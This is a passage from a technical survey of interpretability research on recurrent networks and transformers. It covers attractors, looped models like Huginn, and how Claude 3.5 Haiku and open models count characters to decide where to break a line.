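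A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), used an artificial language in which "extremely" strengthens the sentiment of the next word and "not" reverses the sentiment of the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with modes that faded after the modifiers' effects ended. The method also extends to more than two categories. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a network that sorts text into N classes has attractors that fill a shape of N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two classes and a triangle for three.

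Analysing a network with its input set to zero can miss how it behaves in use. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes networks trained to imitate processes that jump at random between hidden states. The networks settled at a single fixed point without input, but moved in orbits when given random noise, and the size of the orbits grew with the variance of the noise.

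### A different rule at every layer

The layers of an ordinary transformer have different weights, so layer 11 may change a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged, and the model as a whole need not have any fixed points. The model also stops after a set number of layers, so where the state would eventually settle is undefined. Adding the layer number to the state combines the layers into a single rule that maps (h, l) to (h + f_l(h), l + 1), where f_l(h) is layer l's contribution. But this rule has no fixed points, because l always increases, and it is only a list of all the layers.

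Attention makes the rule depend on the text as well. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Paradigm*, argue that a transformer builds some of its transformations while it runs, because its fixed weights turn the current input into further weights, which then act on the tokens. In the same layer, a token may take 90 percent of its information from one neighbour in one sentence and 10 percent in another. Whether attention counts as outside input depends on the definition of the state. If the state includes the vectors of all tokens, attention is part of the rule, and nothing arrives from outside once the model has the text. Most studies of trajectories define the state as one token's vector, which makes attention an input.

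A more basic objection is that a language model's complexity lies mainly in its rule. In physics, simple rules often generate complicated patterns, so it makes sense to study the patterns. But each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has more than 200 million weights, and a token's vector passes through each layer once. Critics can reasonably conclude that we need to understand the layers, and that we won't learn much from the paths they produce.

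A system with complicated parts can still follow a simple law, though. The wiring of the motor cortex is complicated too, and dynamical neuroscientists claim only that the neural population as a whole follows a simple rule in a few dimensions. The objection would be much weaker if a similarly simple rule approximated a transformer's layers.

### Small steps and nearly linear layers

One reason to expect such a rule is that residual updates look like steps in the numerical solution of a differential equation. The simplest method, due to Euler, is

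x(t + Δ) = x(t) + Δ·F(x(t), t)

Euler's update has the form of a transformer layer when Δ = 1 and t is the layer number. But Euler's method follows the differential equation closely only when the steps are small. For dx/dt = −x, starting from 1, the exact value at t = 1 is 0.37. Ten steps of 0.1 give 0.35, but one step of 1 gives 0. The standard transformer design doesn't require small steps, or require neighbouring layers to compute similar functions. Even if the fit were perfect, F would still depend on t, so each layer would have its own field of arrows.

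The nearly linear relation between neighbouring layers is better evidence, because researchers have measured it. Kayal and Dashti found it in the middle layers of all seven Qwen and Llama models they tested, although much of the linearity reflects how little the state changes per layer. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports a more demanding test involving interventions. A linear model with only 32 dimensions predicted almost perfectly how strongly the output of GPT-2-large responds to a vector added at each layer. With the linear model's size fixed, its predictions improved as the language models grew. However, these linear models work within a given context, like the linear rule near one fixed point of a recurrent network, which may not hold elsewhere.

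Under a fully linear law, depth would also add nothing, because thirty-two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. A model that followed this law could not detect when exactly one of two signals is active, the task that needed an extra neuron in the earlier example. If a transformer solves problems of this kind, it does so through the part of the update that the linear rule misses, even if that part is small.

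### Tokens as particles that attract one another

A third approach treats all tokens together and includes attention in the law. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, picture each token as a particle on a sphere, since normalisation keeps the vectors at about the same length. Their simplified law is

dxᵢ/dt = P( Σⱼ e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ / Zᵢ )

Here xᵢ is the position of token i, and the sum is a weighted average of all the tokens' positions. Tokens that point in a direction similar to xᵢ get more weight because their dot product with it is larger, and β sets how strongly the weights depend on this similarity. Zᵢ makes the weights add up to 1, and P removes the part of the motion that would take the token off the sphere. Each token therefore moves towards the others, and mostly towards those already near it.

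With only two tokens at an angle φ, the law reduces to

dφ/dt = −2 sin φ / (1 + e^(β(1 − cos φ)))

For β = 5, the angle between the tokens closes at 0.29 radians per unit of time when they are 20 degrees apart, about 22 times as fast as the 0.013 when they are 90 degrees apart. Many tokens likewise form a few clusters quickly, and these clusters then take far longer to merge into a single point.

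This is a real law of motion, and one can prove theorems about it. Its link to working language models is weaker, because the simplified version has no MLPs and uses the same weights at every layer. An earlier paper, *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), also proves clustering for weights that stay the same from layer to layer. Geshkovski and colleagues show clusters forming in a trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, but this model is unusual in sharing its weights across its 24 layers. That let them run it for 48 layers, and the clustering became stronger. The example supports the theory for models that repeat a layer, but doesn't show how well the theory describes other models.

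### A comparison of cortex and language models

If an ordinary transformer's rule depends so heavily on input, a direct measurement should show it. In *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, an August preprint, Thornhill (2026) compared cortical recordings from animals making decisions with the activity of five language models building answers in several steps. The method, a "dynamics demix", separates change caused by input from change generated by a population's own recurrent connections. Thornhill first checked it on synthetic systems.

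The population's own dynamics dominated in every neural data set, while input dominated in all five language models. When an animal committed to a perceptual decision, the autonomous part of the dynamics grew stronger, in time with the commitment rather than the stimulus. The language models showed no such attractor and committed only at their output layer. In a preplanned control experiment, Thornhill compared recurrent and feedforward networks that were equally accurate at the same task. A measure based on eigenvalues distinguished them, so it is sensitive to architecture and not just to the task.

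That control makes the main result more credible but also less surprising. A transformer has no recurrent connections between its layers, so one would expect it to score low on a measure of recurrence. The comparison may also be biased towards the reported difference, because researchers can record everything that enters a language model but seldom record all the signals that reach a piece of cortex from other brain areas. Unrecorded input that changes smoothly can look like the recorded neurons' own dynamics.

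It is also hard to separate the effects of input and state when the two resemble each other. Suppose x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), where x is the state and u is the input, and u equals x at every step. Then a = 0.9 with b = 0 fits exactly as well as a = 0.5 with b = 0.4, so we can't tell from the data how much of the change is autonomous. Attention tends to make input and state similar because it mixes tokens' vectors.

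Cortex isn't always dominated by its own dynamics either. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode* used recordings of hundreds of neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum of rats adding up sounds before a choice. Sensory input dominated at first. Autonomous dynamics took over later, and the researchers propose that this is when the rat commits to a choice. This agrees with Thornhill about commitment but suggests that a single label for a whole recording can hide a change partway through.

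Thornhill's larger subject is conscious access, and the preprint makes no claim about experience in machines. It names the gap between committing to a decision and becoming conscious of it as its central limitation. It also cites the unfolding argument, according to which one can build a feedforward network with the same behaviour as any recurrent network by copying the recurrent network once for each time step. One therefore can't tell from behaviour whether a system has a law that repeats.

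### Transformers that run in a loop

Some language models do repeat their layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two ordinary layers turn the text into vectors e. A block R of four layers then runs repeatedly on a state s that starts at random,

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

and two final layers turn the last state into a prediction. With 32 loops, the eight layers do the work of 132. The model can thus carry out a long computation in its internal state without writing anything down, which researchers call latent reasoning.

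The block receives e again at every loop so that the end point depends on the text and not on the random start. A one-dimensional example is the rule sᵢ = 0.5sᵢ₋₁ + e. If e is 3, a state that starts at 0 goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6, and a state that starts at 10 goes to 8, 7, 6.5 and so on towards the same value. If e is 4, the state settles at 8. If e served only as the starting state, the rule would be sᵢ = 0.5sᵢ₋₁, which takes every text to zero. A further reason for the random start, according to *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), is that it discourages the model from memorising a particular number of loops.

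Geiping and colleagues followed the states of individual tokens in Huginn. Many settled at a fixed point. Others, such as the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette, moved in orbits, and some drifted steadily in one direction, which the researchers call sliders. These patterns recurred from different random starting states. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model might use orbits to help with arithmetic and sliders to count loops, but they didn't test either idea.

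Such patterns are rare. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, classified the tokens of school maths problems and found that about 0.02 percent of them failed to reach a fixed point in Huginn. With the long persona prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used, the share rose to 0.14 percent. The figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but these cases were also rare with other thresholds.

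A looped model's state can reach a fixed point from one loop to the next and still change within each loop. Suppose layer 1 turns x into x/2 + 4 and layer 2 subtracts 1. Starting from 6, the state goes to 7 and back to 6 in every loop, so it looks constant if recorded only at the end of each loop. Blayney and colleagues found such cycles in three of the four looped models they studied closely, with a separate fixed point for each layer. The fourth, Ouro, which doesn't receive its input again at each loop, kept drifting.

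Training only partly explains the fixed points, because Blayney and colleagues also found them in networks with random weights and repeated input, under most forms of normalisation. We can therefore infer little about what a model has learned from the existence of a fixed point, although training may determine where the point lies for each text.

Blayney and colleagues tested whether stability matters by changing it directly. They trained small models in which a single number, ρ, sets how much of the state carries over from one loop to the next. Training used at most 16 loops. With ρ = 0.25, the models' states and predictions stayed stable when they ran for longer. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and the model predicted text worse and worse beyond the depths used in training. This evidence is more direct than any on ordinary transformers, because a dynamical property predicts a failure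 and changing that property can cause or prevent it.

Looping alone doesn't guarantee stability. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) measured how much one loop shrinks or amplifies a small disturbance. In Huginn, one loop multiplied the disturbance by 0.892. At that rate, less than 3 percent would remain after 32 loops. In Sona, another looped model, the factor was between 1.05 and 1.07, so disturbances grew. Tokens in the same text also converge after different numbers of loops. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that later tokens in Huginn can converge before earlier ones, and that a token's position was only weakly related to the number of loops it needed (a correlation of 0.14).

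It is still unclear whether the orbits compute anything. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that they may just be slowly fading modes that delay settling after the rest of the state has converged. For example, a mode that turns by 30 degrees and shrinks by 5 percent per loop completes a circle in 12 loops with 54 percent of its size left. On a plot of 32 loops it would look like an orbit, although it is spiralling towards a fixed point. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) uses a stricter test by checking whether the full state, not just a two-dimensional projection, returns to an earlier value. Switching off an orbit and seeing whether the answer changes would be even more informative.

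Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's state settles. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a fixed point as a sign that the model has finished reasoning. But a state can settle on a wrong answer, so *Input-Conditioned Search* examines convergence and correctness separately. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether stable end points help reasoning or restrict it.

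### The loop through generated text

Even an ordinary transformer applies the same computation repeatedly when it generates text, because the whole model runs again with the same weights for each new token. If it always picks the most likely token, the text so far determines everything that follows. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chat models usually do, the law of motion gives the probability of each continuation.

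Because the text only grows, any cycle has to be in its most recent part. A model that always picks the most likely token and sees only the last k tokens has V^k possible states, where V is the size of its vocabulary. It must eventually repeat a state, and from then on it cycles forever. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a window of 1,000, there are 10^5000 states, so a repeat is guaranteed only after far more tokens than any realistic text contains. A model stuck repeating one phrase is in a short cycle of this kind.

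This loop passes on much less information than a latent one. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so each token conveys at most 16 bits, whereas the state inside its latent loop has 5,280 numbers at each position. The objection about complicated rules is also weaker here. As a model works out more of a problem over thousands of written tokens, more of its reasoning takes place between runs of the network, where a simple description of the path could be useful.

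So far nobody has found a law of motion for transformers that explains much. The index that Ugail and Howard computed from GPT-2 medium distinguishes kinds of generated text, but it doesn't predict the next state. Kelly proposes to explain models' behaviour by the trajectories of their text, but concedes that the evidence supports only the preconditions for such an account.

### Which tools apply

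The tools of dynamical analysis don't all require the same conditions. A Jacobian exists for any smooth function, so one can always calculate how a small disturbance at layer 10 changes layer 20. Fixed points and attractors describe what happens when a rule is applied repeatedly, so using them requires a system that repeats the same rule.

| System | What repeats | Applies literally | Applies only by analogy |
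|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | The whole update | Fixed points, attractors, orbits, linear rules near them | – |
| Looped transformer | The looped block, with the text held fixed | The same tools, for the looped block | A law covering the layers before and after the loop |
| Text generation | The whole model, once per token | Probabilities of continuations, cycles in a limited window | A fixed point of the complete text |
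| Ordinary transformer, layer by layer | Only the form of the update | Jacobians, growth or shrinkage of disturbances between given layers | Fixed points, attractors, orbits |

Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that transformers, unlike the brain, don't follow any explicit computation in time. They found that displaced states in Llama 3.1 8B moved back towards the original path, but this can be explained without an attractor if certain layers shrink certain disturbances, which one can test layer by layer. Calling it an attractor adds the prediction that the state would keep returning if the process went on, and an ordinary transformer has no further layers in which to check this.

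## One computation described both ways: where to break a line

Researchers can explain particular things a transformer does without finding a law of motion for it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, determines where to end a line of text. The paper describes the same mechanism as features, as curves and as a circuit of attention heads, so readers can compare what each description adds.

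### "Aluminum" and "tin"

Much of the text that models learn from, such as source code, emails and scanned documents, has lines of limited width, so a model has to predict the line breaks too. A person can see when a line is full, but a model receives only an identifying number for each token, which doesn't give the token's length.

Gurnee and colleagues use two prompts with a limit of 50 characters per line. One stops partway through its third line, at "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the other gives the atomic number as 50 instead. Both leave eight characters on the line. In the first prompt, "aluminum" and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. In the second, "tin" and its space bring the line to 46, so the word fits.

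The prompts don't include the line-length limit. Their first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the limit is between 49 and 52. The second line doesn't narrow this range. "Aluminum" would fit if the limit were 51 or 52, so even a perfect reader couldn't be certain that a newline comes next. Haiku gave a newline a probability of 0.79.

For larger experiments, the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku usually predicted newlines in the right places.

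### Counting the characters

The researchers first tried to find the mechanism by using probes and copying activity between prompts, but made little progress. They were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They also didn't expect the model to store the width only at newline tokens.

An attribution graph built from a dictionary of 10 million features revealed the right variables. In the "aluminum" prompt, features for the current character count and for the width of the previous line activate features for the number of characters remaining. These combine with a feature for the upcoming word "aluminum" to activate a feature that predicts a newline.

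The model starts its count from the lengths of the tokens, which their initial vectors encode. Several attention heads in the first layer then estimate the total. Each head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so a head that stays on the newline for four tokens and then spreads over eight will signal about 16 characters at first and about 48 later. The head adjusts this estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short. The heads switch at different points, so their sum distinguishes many more counts than any single head does. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

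A linear probe on the residual stream after those two layers reaches 0.985, but when the researchers trained 150 probes there, one for each count, the typical error was five characters. A single character can determine whether a word fits, and the representation becomes sharper over the next layers. The linear probe's score shows only that some direction tracks the count. The model may not store the count along one straight line, because the state could also change with the count in other directions.

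In the dictionary, ten features represent the count and together cover 1 to 150. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap and are wider at higher counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them.

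To describe the same thing geometrically, the researchers averaged the state over all tokens with the same count. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components accounted for 95 percent of their variance. The ten features lie along this curve and approximate it closely, with slight kinks.

The curve's shape is weak evidence by itself, because a random walk would also put about 91 percent of its variance in six components. The stronger evidence that Haiku uses the curve comes from two interventions. First, the researchers removed the count subspace at one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, but hardly changed elsewhere. Removing a random subspace of the same size had little effect.

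Then they replaced one count with another. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average state for 42 characters and added the average for some other count c:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this in three neighbouring early layers, and changed the token before it to match. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether Haiku broke the line. By Pohl and colleagues' criteria, the curve is therefore functional as well as sensitive to the count.

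### Rotating one curve against another

Haiku must next compare the count with the line width. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query, and each earlier token's vector by another to get a key. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more the head attends to that earlier token. Here, the query contains the count, and the key at the last newline contains the width.

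If the character count and the line width were each stored as a single number, the head could only multiply them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, and a count of 60 and a width of 100 would give 6,000, although the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 40. Points on a circle work better because their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which depends on the difference between count and width. Suppose each character moves a point 2 degrees around the circle, so that a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If the head first rotates the count forward by 16 degrees, the dot product is largest when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the width.

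However, one circle gives a broad peak. A second circle, in two more dimensions, makes the peak narrower. This second circle turns 10 degrees per character, and the head rotates it by 80 degrees.

| Characters remaining | Slow circle | Fast circle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.72 | −0.77 | −0.02 |
| 44 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

At 44 characters the fast circle has completed a full turn, so the average rises again. Haiku's curves show a fainter version of this rebound, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Ringing results from packing many counts into few dimensions. In terms of features, it is the interference that comes with superposition.

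Haiku has attention heads called boundary heads. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and an equal width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. A boundary head's matrices bring the similarity close to 1, and it peaks where the count is slightly smaller than the width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

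A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space accurately. Its output is close to a fixed vector multiplied by the amount of attention, so it is about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Haiku uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that distinguishes these cases. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others, which is good evidence that the geometric description is more than a visualization.

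A boundary head applies its rotation once, to compare two quantities, whereas the state in the motor cortex rotates over time. The model's state also moves along the counting curve as a line fills up, but the length of each new token determines how far it moves. The heads in the first layer compute the count at every token from the text since the last newline, rather than updating the previous count. In the terms of the motor cortex debate, this is tuning, because the position on the curve is a function of the count.

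### Choosing between the word and the newline

The last step compares the space remaining with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues took the states about 90 percent of the way through the model and averaged them for each number of characters remaining, and separately for each length of the next token. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

Keeping the two numbers in separate directions makes the decision easy. Let the state be (i, j), where i is the number of characters remaining and j is the number in the next token, including its leading space. With 8 characters remaining, "aluminum" gives (8, 9) and "tin" gives (8, 4), and the line i = j separates words that fit from words that don't. If both numbers added to the same direction, (8, 9) and (9, 8) would both give 17, although the word fits only in the second case.

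On real text, the plane that separates the averages distinguished newlines from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen newline case scored higher than a randomly chosen other case 91 percent of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku can't always guess the next word. The evidence here is weaker than for the count, because the researchers changed the number of characters remaining and saw the newline prediction change, but they report no such test for the length of the next word. They also think words of several tokens must need an additional mechanism.

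### Visual illusions

If the explanation is right, making the counting heads miscount should disrupt the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads in other kinds of text and found that some attend to the characters "@@". In git diffs, which list changes to code, "@@" marks a place where one might want to start counting.

They then put "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length. This disrupted the newline prediction, and heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one now also attended to "@@". Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The few with a large effect mostly resembled code or delimiters. Strings that distracted the heads more also tended to change the prediction more. "@@" also misled Haiku when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was longer.

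The researchers compare these effects to optical illusions, in which a misleading cue changes how long a line looks. The illusions support the circuit description in particular, because the idea of trying "@@" came from studying specific heads outside the original task. Neither the ten features nor the shape of the curve would have suggested it.

### Duality and the complexity tax

| Step | As features | As geometry | As a circuit |
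|---|---|---|---|
| Count the characters | Ten features with overlapping ranges | A curve in six dimensions | Mainly 11 attention heads in two layers |
| Detect the end of the line | Count and width features activate features for the space remaining | One curve rotates onto another with an offset | About three boundary heads per layer that read from the last newline |
| Choose | Features for the space remaining and the next word activate a newline feature | A plane separates sums of two nearly perpendicular vectors | Paths from the boundary heads and the next-word prediction meet |

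Gurnee and colleagues call features and geometry dual descriptions of the same object. The features act as local coordinates on the curve, while the geometry describes the whole curve. The two descriptions agree except for small errors in reconstructing the state from the features.

The geometric description is simpler, though. If ten features describe the count and ten describe the width, a boundary head may involve up to 100 pairs of features. The geometric description needs one rotation, with the same offset at every width. Gurnee and colleagues say a description that stops at the features may be true but is needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax".

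This is the study's best argument for geometry, but the simpler description leaves out some detail. Three features are active at roughly 20 to 45 characters. One responds at all line widths, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and the third responds more strongly near the end of the line. An average over every token with the same count hides these differences. The more complex description in terms of features therefore keeps some detail that could matter, for example in explaining why the model counts less accurately at certain widths.

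Gurnee and colleagues used features as a starting point, and relied on them alone for the more semantic steps, such as predicting "aluminum". But dozens of features at first seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and the researchers understood them only after measuring their activity on text with known line widths.

### Attempts to reproduce the result

Outsiders can't inspect Haiku's weights, so independent checks have to use open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and looked for the same curve in several model families.

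| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best probe R² (layer) | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 (11) | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 (5) | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.79 (5) | 97.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 (6) | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 0.36 (6) | 78.8% |

The count was easiest to read at later layers than it was in Haiku, and it mostly needed three dimensions instead of six. A random walk would have about 83 percent of its variance in three components. By this measure, the curves in the stronger models are smoother than a random walk, but GPT-2's isn't. Size doesn't explain the differences in accuracy, since Pythia 410M did far better than the much larger GPT-2 XL. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more. In Llama and Gemma 2, features from sparse autoencoders also responded most strongly to particular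 ranges of counts and reconstructed the curve well.

Some of T-Tech's geometric findings are less secure. The curve turns clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others, which T-Tech treats as a difference between the models. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing one sign reverses the turn. T-Tech also found that the curve goes round once in about 155 characters in the stronger models, which probably reflects the experiment's 150-character lines. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) extended the counts in Llama 3.1 8B to 300, and the curve didn't go round a second time.

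T-Tech's results are correlational, but Todd and colleagues also intervened. When they removed the three main components of the count in Llama, its average error at a line width of 150 rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random dimensions had no such effect. The result reproduces the main causal finding in an open model.

They then trained Llama to bring its count closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where to break lines. The average error across all widths fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. Training the model so that a single probe's reading equaled the count did nearly as well, at 7.9, so most of the improvement came from a more accurate count and little from the helix itself. Copying only the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only slightly, to 12.9, so most of the improvement lay outside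 the helix's three dimensions and the helix is an incomplete description of what the model uses.

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, though two of the three had also worked on the Haiku study. They asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words and found three attention heads that track how much of the sentence remains. These heads compare a curve for the current position with one for the target length, and the comparison shows the same ringing as in Haiku.

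The model can also infer the target. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third would end. They then replaced its activity at the ends of the first two strings with activity from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. In ordinary text, the three heads' output also signalled an approaching end in DNA sequences, tweets and the cells of text tables. The researchers didn't intervene in those cases, so the heads may contribute less there than their activity suggests.

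### Variables that nobody knows in advance

Gurnee and colleagues warn that their geometric method takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for continuous variables that are already known. They could average the states for each count because they knew the count at every token. Researchers couldn't sort tokens this way by a concept they hadn't thought of, or by one with no obvious scale. Gurnee and colleagues call for methods that find such structures automatically.

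Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose an approach that starts from features. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that sparse autoencoders usually split a curve among many partly redundant features. In the case of calendar years, some features responded to the decade and others to the last digit, so no single feature would show that the years form a curve.

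To find which features belong to the same curve, they record which features are active together and fit a coupling J_ij for each pair, which measures how features i and j are related after accounting for the other features. A strong positive coupling means the two tend to be active together, and a strong negative one means they exclude each other. Either can indicate that the features belong to the same curve, because features for Monday and Thursday, for instance, may describe the same variable without being active together. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions worked less well.

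The method recovered the known structures for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found one the researchers hadn't been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because many features respond to several things at once, which makes the groups less distinct. Someone also has to work out what variable a newly found group represents.

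## When similar representations hide different computations

The three descriptions of Haiku's character count were consistent, since the features lay along the curve and the attention heads rotated it. When descriptions agree in this way, researchers can choose whichever unit is most convenient. But two networks can share their dynamics and differ in their representations, or the reverse. Whether the networks appear to work alike then depends on which unit a researcher chooses.

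### Same fixed points, different shapes

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used every combination of four architectures, two activation functions (the nonlinear function each unit applies), three sizes and four penalties on large weights, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starting points. One task was the three-bit memory task that Sussillo and Barak had used. The other two were producing a sine wave at a given frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

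The researchers compared the networks' geometry using SVCCA, which keeps the main directions of each network's activity, finds the linear transformations that best align two networks' activity, and averages the resulting correlations. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. On the adding task, trained networks with one activation function (ReLU) even resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained networks with the other function (tanh). Because the untrained networks had learned nothing, this similarity must reflect something besides the computation.

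To compare the dynamics, they found each network's fixed points, started the network near each one 100 times, and recorded which fixed point it reached. The graphs of these transitions were much the same for every architecture.

The comparison favours dynamics somewhat, because the graph leaves out distances, speeds and the paths between fixed points, so fewer differences between networks can show up in it. The method also needs equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the networks with an unusual number (under 10 percent). The agreement was also incomplete on the adding task, where the line attractors clustered by activation function, and the more complex architectures spread the running total over many slow modes while the simplest used one. Still, someone who looked only at shapes would have separated networks that solve the memory task in essentially the same way.

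### Comparing rules from recordings

Finding fixed points requires a network's equations, which nobody has for a brain. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which needs only recordings.

Its first step, delay embedding, joins each measurement to earlier ones. Suppose a state turns by 30 degrees per step and an experimenter records only one of its two coordinates, x. When x is 0, it may be about to rise or about to fall. But the previous value settles which, since

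x(t+1) = 1.73·x(t) − x(t−1)

holds at every step. The earlier value makes up for the missing coordinate.

The second step fits a matrix A that turns each list of values into the next one. In the example, the list is (x(t), x(t−1)) and A has the rows (1.73, −1) and (1, 0). With enough delays, a linear rule can also approximate many nonlinear systems.

The third step compares the matrices of two systems:

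d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

Here C can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose A₁ halves the first coordinate and preserves the second, while A₂ preserves the first and halves the second. Swapping the coordinates of A₂ makes the two matrices identical, so d is 0. If A₂ instead halves both coordinates, no rotation or reflection can make the matrices match, and d is 0.5. This difference matters because the first system retains one quantity, while the second loses both over time.

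Ostrow and colleagues applied DSA to 240 networks trained on the three-bit memory task. A simple classifier could identify the networks' architecture and activation function from the distances between the shapes of their representations, but it did little better than guessing when given the DSA distances. This result is independent support for the earlier finding of shared dynamics.

They also tested the opposite case, using three kinds of noisy network that model a decision between two options. One has two attractors, one has a line attractor, and one has a single attractor to which the state leaks back. They adjusted the inputs so that the average paths of all three were indistinguishable. A simpler system, dx/dt = λx + u(t), shows how this is possible. In the table, each version starts at x = 0.

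| λ | Input u(t) | Path | What remains of a disturbance of 0.1 after 2 units of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − t | x = t | 0.74 |
| 0 | 1 | x = t | 0.10 |
| −1 | 1 + t | x = t | 0.01 |

The paths are identical, but the first system amplifies a disturbance, the second preserves it and the third damps it. In the decision networks, comparing the average paths couldn't distinguish the three kinds, but a classifier using DSA distances was almost always right.

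Part of that advantage comes from DSA using individual noisy trials, while the geometric comparison used averages, which removed most of the noise. The noise is informative because it acts as a series of small disturbances. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) proposes another distance that can tell such systems apart by comparing how noise unfolds over time. So the experiment counts against judging a computation by its average path, but not against using geometry in general.

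DSA also helped show that the shared dynamics reported in 2019 aren't the only way to do these tasks. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained a standard network, then trained a second one with a penalty for any activity from which a linear formula could predict the first network's activity. On the three-bit task, the second network remembered the bits without holding them at attractors. On the adding task, it oscillated, and the shape of its path showed which signal it was adding up. Measured by DSA, these networks differed from the standard ones far more than the standard ones differed among themselves. They also outperformed the standard networks in some hard tests outside the training conditions.

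The task therefore doesn't determine the fixed points. Ordinary training and many architectures are biased toward simple solutions, but training can produce varied solutions even without a penalty. Turner (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found several types of solution to each task studied, and some differences appeared only when the networks had to extrapolate. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) likewise reports structurally distinct solutions for one task and one loss function. Finding line attractors in trained networks gives a neuroscientist a good hypothesis about the brain, but it doesn't prove that the brain must use them.

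### When two rules count as the same

Ostrow and colleagues say that DSA measures how far two systems are from being conjugate. Two systems are conjugate if one can relabel the states of the first as states of the second so that their steps match. In symbols, h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), where f and g are the systems' update rules and h is the relabelling. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) show in *Beyond DSA* that a small DSA distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

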